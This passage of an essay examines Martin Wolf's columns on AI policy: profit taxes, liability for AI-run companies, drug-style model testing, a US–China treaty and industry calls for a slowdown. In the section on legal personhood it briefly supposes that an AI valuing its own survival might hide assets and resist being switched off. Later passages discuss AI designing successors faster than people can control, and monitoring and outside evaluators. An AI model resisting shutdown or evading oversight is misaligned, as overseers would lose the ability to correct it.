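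These objections should trouble anyone who shares Wolf's fears, because the plan would bring the richest companies and the state closer together. But the editorial called for putting growth first, along with sensible safety rules, and leaving tax reform until it proved necessary. A week later Wolf wrote in the same newspaper that we must prepare now or "it will be far too late". If wealth does turn into political power, his case is stronger, since the owners will find it easier to block a tax once they are richer. Congress could pass a tax early that would take effect only if profits rose sharply at the expense of wages.

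### Who answers for a machine?

Sharing the money would not settle who is responsible when an AI does harm. In the column of 10 June 2026 that The Irish Times republished, Wolf calls accountability a core part of being human. The threat of prison can deter a chief executive from crime. An AI doesn't suffer or bleed, and Wolf does not believe that it can bear moral responsibility, so some person must answer for what it does. He also asks who would be responsible for war crimes if AI came to direct armies of robots.

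His example was an idea from Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. Milei had argued in the *Financial Times* that month for "non-human corporations", companies "operated by AI agents or robots", according to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026). They would have limited liability, so investors could lose only what they had put in. Milei compared the idea with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam had been for the age of sail.

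Wolf overstated what happened when he wrote that Milei had announced the "creation" of such a company. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins thought Milei had introduced legislation, but the Buenos Aires Herald, in *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies'*, describes only a proposal. The anonymous website Mentat reports that the bill Argentina filed left out the proposal, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person.

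The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the same newspaper. He accepted that corporations already have legal rights without being human, but said that people still make their decisions, whereas an AI running a company might exploit loopholes or take wild risks without fear of jail. Wolf quotes his warning that a country granting AIs legal personhood might become "not a company state, but an AI state".

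Milei answered that courts can't jail ordinary companies either, but can fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He thought an AI that valued its own survival would fear such penalties. He added that companies run by AI might appear whether or not the law recognised them, and that recognition would give the authorities clear powers over them. He also cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* as a reason to expect machines to be cautious, although most of its stories are about robots whose rules lead to trouble.

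The law often disciplines companies through their money, as Milei says, but this works because shareholders lose money from fines and managers lose their jobs over scandals. Dissolving a company would not destroy the AI that ran it, and somebody could put another copy in charge of a new company the next morning. An AI that did care about its own survival might be worse, because it would have a reason to hide its assets and resist being switched off. Limited liability adds to the problem, because a company with $10,000 in the bank can do $10 million of damage, and no fine will recover the difference.

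The Dutch East India Company is an awkward precedent for both sides. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) describes how the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade with nobody else. Human beings ran the company, which made punishment possible, but somebody still had to be willing to punish them. No court tried Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who led the conquest in 1621, and he later served a second term as governor-general.

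Still, a country can recognise companies run largely by AI and keep humans responsible for them. British law already requires every company to have at least one human director. A similar rule would let software run the business while a named person answered for it, provided that person could stop the software and was not just a stranger paid to sign the forms.

Wolf's own proposal is much broader. He wants "owners, managers and officials" to face civil and criminal penalties for damage that AI causes, and says that programmers should be accountable too. Taken literally, this would make a teacher whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares liable for damage that Microsoft's AI causes. Presumably he has controlling owners in mind, but he doesn't say so, and making every shareholder liable would abolish the limited liability that most large companies depend on.

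A harder objection is that nobody may have been able to foresee the harm. Serious crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a programmer can train a model carefully and still not know what it will do in a situation nobody tested. Jailing that programmer would be unjust and would probably drive careful people out of the work. Civil law could instead impose strict liability, which makes those who carry on a dangerous activity pay for the damage even if they were careful. Courts have long applied it to blasting and to keeping wild animals. The company could buy insurance, and the premium would give it a reason to be careful. Prison could then be reserved for managers who saw alarming test results and released the product anyway. Wolf's statement covers all of these cases without distinguishing them.

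Even civil liability is hard to apply when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it to turn down loans. The *Financial Times* article *How to close AI's accountability loophole* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the court must decide whether a chatbot is a product. It also notes that American governments can use error-prone AI to refuse people benefits without an explanation or an appeal to a human, which they can do without AI being a legal person. Wolf's principle is a good one for such cases, because an identifiable office chose the software and an official could answer for it.

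Legal liability offers much less protection against the worst dangers Wolf lists. If an AI helped someone release a lethal pathogen, the damages would exceed any company's assets, and a prison sentence would come only after people had died. Wolf therefore also wants governments to test AI before companies release it.

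## Whether AI can be regulated or slowed

In 2023 Wolf did not believe that governments could control AI, by testing it or in any other way. He compared humanity to Doctor Faustus, who bargains for knowledge and power whatever the consequences, and added that the world had many competing Faustuses. He thought nobody could predict all the effects of such a versatile technology, just as nobody in the 15th century could have predicted those of the printing press. So countries would never agree on what to prevent, and if a few did, the rest would carry on. In 1433 the Chinese empire stopped trying to project naval power, and it was eventually defeated by countries that had continued.

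He was hardly more hopeful in January 2025. Hassabis had called at Davos for effective global limits on AI, but Wolf thought the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate on safety, partly because they disagreed about how to use the technology. He recalled Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humans have destroyed all thinking machines in a holy war, and said the idea might prove wise. He added, "But I am realistic: AI is out of Pandora's Box." The two governments had reached one small agreement two months earlier, when Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no concessions from either side and included no inspections.

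In June 2026 Wolf moved from resignation to calling for action within two weeks. He first wrote, in the column reposted as *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble*, that humanity would "pause the whole thing" if it had "any collective sense" and the capacity to stop itself, but that it had neither. A week later he thought governments should certainly try to regulate AI, though they would probably fail. A week after that he wrote that there must be a global agreement. By September he supported slowing innovation down.

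Wolf has changed his mind less than this suggests, since he can predict that nobody will stop AI and still wish that somebody would, and slowing a technology is different from halting it. His view did change on whether countries could agree. In 2023 he thought they could not even agree on what to prevent, but by June 2026 he could name dangers that the United States and China might both want to contain.

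### The argument of June 2026

In his 10 June column, which The Irish Times republished, Wolf sorts the harms into three rough classes. The first is a collapse of fundamental human values, including accountability. He asks whether people will still make the effort to understand things once machines do the thinking, or will become "spoon-fed". The second is huge specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. The third is widespread disruption of the economy and society.

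Wolf's evidence on cyberattacks is Anthropic's warning about its own model, Mythos. In April 2026 the company withheld Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI assessed the warning in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Wolf offers no evidence on pathogens, and says only that the possibility is terrifying.

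Most of his remedies suit the specific dangers much better than they suit the other two classes. An inspector can test whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but not whether children will stop thinking for themselves. If they did stop, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not reverse it.

Wolf's next premise is that developers will not restrain themselves. In the Financial Times on 17 June, he cites social media, where spreading lies and frauds "can be good business". The comparison is weaker than he thinks, because a social network can make money from a post that ruins somebody's life, while an AI company makes nothing from a plague and might not survive the scandal. But the AI company does gain from being first, and the rest of the world would suffer nearly all the harm from a catastrophe. A decent company could therefore take risks that nobody else would choose, especially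 if it believed that a less careful rival would otherwise be first.

Wolf's better evidence is that a leading developer, Anthropic, admits to being in this position. He quotes a post in which the company wrote that it was handing AI systems a growing share of its development work, and that the trend pointed to a system capable of "autonomously designing and developing its own successor", or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic added that slowing the technology down, if possible, "would likely be a good thing". Wolf comments that the company may want to slow down but can't control what its competitors do.

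Wolf bases his account of the competition on the work of the historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. In Wolf's summary, Ferguson thinks the United States has left its companies alone largely because of the race with China. Controlling the "mafia-like" competition among American firms would then require an agreement between the two countries.

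The United States could require tests of AI without China's agreement, as it does for medicines. American laboratories also compete with one another. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 because of ChatGPT, which came from San Francisco. A law that made every American laboratory pause for the same test would leave their relative positions much the same. Fear of China does make such a law harder to pass, and it gives companies a convenient argument against rules they would dislike anyway.

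### Testing AI like a medicine

In his first June column, Wolf wrote that controls on new drugs and nuclear weapons could not be precedents for AI, because AI is not a single class of products and will not belong only to states. Within two weeks he had proposed a disarmament treaty and a testing regime like the one for medicines. His comparison of AI with the atomic bomb on 10 June does not contradict the first column, because it concerns how much harm AI might do, not whether AI can be controlled. But his proposals use the methods of control he had rejected, and he never explains why they would now work.

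Mandatory safety trials for AI models might work if they covered only selected dangers. In 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, the United States began requiring evidence that drugs are safe. Researchers can test a drug's safety because they know who will take it and what it is supposed to do. No similar trial can show whether an AI model is safe in general, but one could come much closer to showing whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. Researchers could give one group of biology students the model and another only the internet, then see which group got further on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills.

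A regulator would learn less from a good test result than from a good drug trial, because companies alter their models after release and users find ways around the safeguards. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Release is also a late point at which to test because of recursive self-improvement: a laboratory could spend months using an untested model to build its next one before it sold either. Testing would have to begin inside the company, during training.

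The American government had already started to intervene when Wolf made his proposal. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, five days before Wolf's column, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

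This is the control over releases that Wolf wanted, but without much of what makes drug regulation tolerable. A drug company knows what it has to demonstrate and can challenge a refusal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, as The Information reported that month. A government that can withdraw a product without publishing its reasons can use that power to protect the public, but also to punish a company that has annoyed it.

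Wolf has more confidence in the European Union, which he calls the "regulator of first (or last) resort". He says people around the world trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI, probably because they expect business to have less influence over the EU. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that a median of 53 per cent of people across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

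Such powers protect Europeans quite well against a chatbot that cheats its customers, but less well against a pathogen, which could reach Europe from a country where the Commission has no authority over the model that helped to make it. The EU can still influence companies elsewhere, because few will want to give up the European market or build a separate model for it. But Wolf is right that any agreement would have to center on the United States and China, where companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

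### A disarmament treaty

Wolf suggests that the two countries identify the biggest dangers and agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty". He doesn't say what either side would give up, or how the other would verify it.

Whether the two governments could agree depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped. If each would stop too, they need only a reliable way to check. If each would try to pull ahead instead, each must also fear retaliation if caught. Engineered pathogens look like the easier case, since a virus would infect people in both countries and neither government gains when a terrorist can make one. Hacking is harder because both governments do it to each other and want to get better at it. Wolf groups the two dangers together, but a treaty might be possible for pathogens and not for hacking.

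Inspectors would also need something to count. In nuclear arms control they can look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres that are hard to hide. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, which gives Europe some influence over AI that Wolf does not mention.

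But a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, while a given level of AI keeps getting cheaper to train. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in four years, even if chips didn't improve. Counting chips could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years, and governments would have to use those years to prepare for it.

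The diplomatic signs are poor. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. This is closer in spirit to Wolf's global agreement, but a body that China founds and hosts is unlikely to reassure Washington, and it could promote cooperation without limiting AI. Countries can still reach global agreements. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted one on pandemics, though without the United States. A columnist republished by Female Invest therefore goes too far in saying "there's no hope of global regulation of anything any more", on the grounds that technology companies act globally and states don't.

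### The call to slow down

The summary above Wolf's column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes slowing innovation as hard "both practically and politically" but "the right decision". By the time the column appeared there on 21 September, leading figures in the industry were also asking for a slowdown.

In July, staff of rival laboratories jointly asked Washington for help, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Nolan, the signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not want one immediately. They were worried that AI was starting to design its successors faster than people could understand or control. In early September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment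 and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means getting a model to act as its makers intend.

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, Amodei called for a global AI slowdown in a 3,800-word essay (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). He proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, on the same terms as employees, so that they could check its safety measures, report incidents and examine models during training. Elon Musk, who owns a competing laboratory, replied that Amodei was right, according to the Chinese blogger 瓦砾村夫 (*Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*, 2026). Altman and Hassabis also backed the call.

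This weakens one of Wolf's reasons for expecting failure. In June he could point to one company that wanted to slow down but feared the others, and by September the heads of several of those others had publicly agreed with it. Such statements are easy to make, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who want governments or rivals to impose restraint because they don't think they can safely slow down alone. They also have a legal reason to want the government involved, since competitors who agree to delay their products may be forming a cartel.

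Not everyone accepts the danger they describe. Wolf mentioned in June that the economist Noah Smith expected AI to seize the world. In September Smith's blog published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, in which the futurist Naam (2026) questions the idea of runaway self-improvement. One reason for doubt is that AI may speed up only part of the research. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second alone, the whole job takes 55 per cent as long as before, so research goes less than twice as fast. Even without an explosion, regulators would then have only a little over half the time they had expected.

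In November, Amodei proposed legislation close to what Wolf had asked for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laboratories would have to assess their risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Unlike Wolf's test before release, the legislation would cover models that are never released. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

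He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are even roughly right, Wolf has good reason to say that one company's restraint is not enough.

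*AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December 2026, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He means that established companies are asking for rules to keep out competitors. This does happen, and a testing regime that costs $20 million a model would inconvenience Anthropic but put a small firm out of business. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which small firms can't afford to train. A compulsory wait would also hurt the leading company more than its competitors. Sacks's objection is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to draft the law, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

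### Attempting what will probably fail

Wolf thinks regulation will probably fail and that governments should try it regardless. This can be perfectly rational. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the damage that success would prevent, *C* the cost of trying and *H* the extra harm that a failed attempt would do, then:

Expected gain = p × B − C − (1 − p) × H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working treaty would prevent £1,000 billion of damage, that negotiating and policing it would cost £10 billion, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of success. If failure does no further harm, the expected gain is 100 − 10, or £90 billion, so the attempt is well worth making. But if failure does £200 billion of harm, the result is 100 − 10 − 180, an expected loss of £90 billion. The attempt breaks even when the harm from failure is £100 billion. Wolf discusses the chance of success but leaves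 out the harm of failure, which matters just as much to the answer.

A failed agreement could do harm if one side kept its promise and the other cheated. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly expanded a germ-weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, fears that Americans would lose out by slowing down. The fear is reasonable if they slow down alone and for long, but much less so if they take steps that are small, easy to check and quick to reverse. Letting evaluators into a laboratory, for example, gives China almost nothing, even if no Chinese company does the same.

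Controls can also be worth having even if they only partly succeed, as those on nuclear weapons did. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Nine have them now, including North Korea, which controls failed to stop. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, favours faster progress and has long doubted that Washington would do much to delay AI, partly because of political polarisation and competition with China. But in July he wrote that fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown after all.

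In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and would put more effort into it. For example, a hospital that has repaired its software is safer from AI-driven attacks, whoever built the model used, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply the genes of a dangerous virus. Neither measure needs China's agreement, and both would still be useful if a treaty collapsed.

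Wolf called his programme of 17 June readiness, but it includes no measures of this kind. Adding them would strengthen his case for trying, because they would reduce the harm that a failed treaty could do. They are no substitute for slowing down, though, because hospitals take years to replace their computers and vaccine factories take a long time to build. A country that relies on resilience therefore has more reason than most to want AI to arrive slowly.
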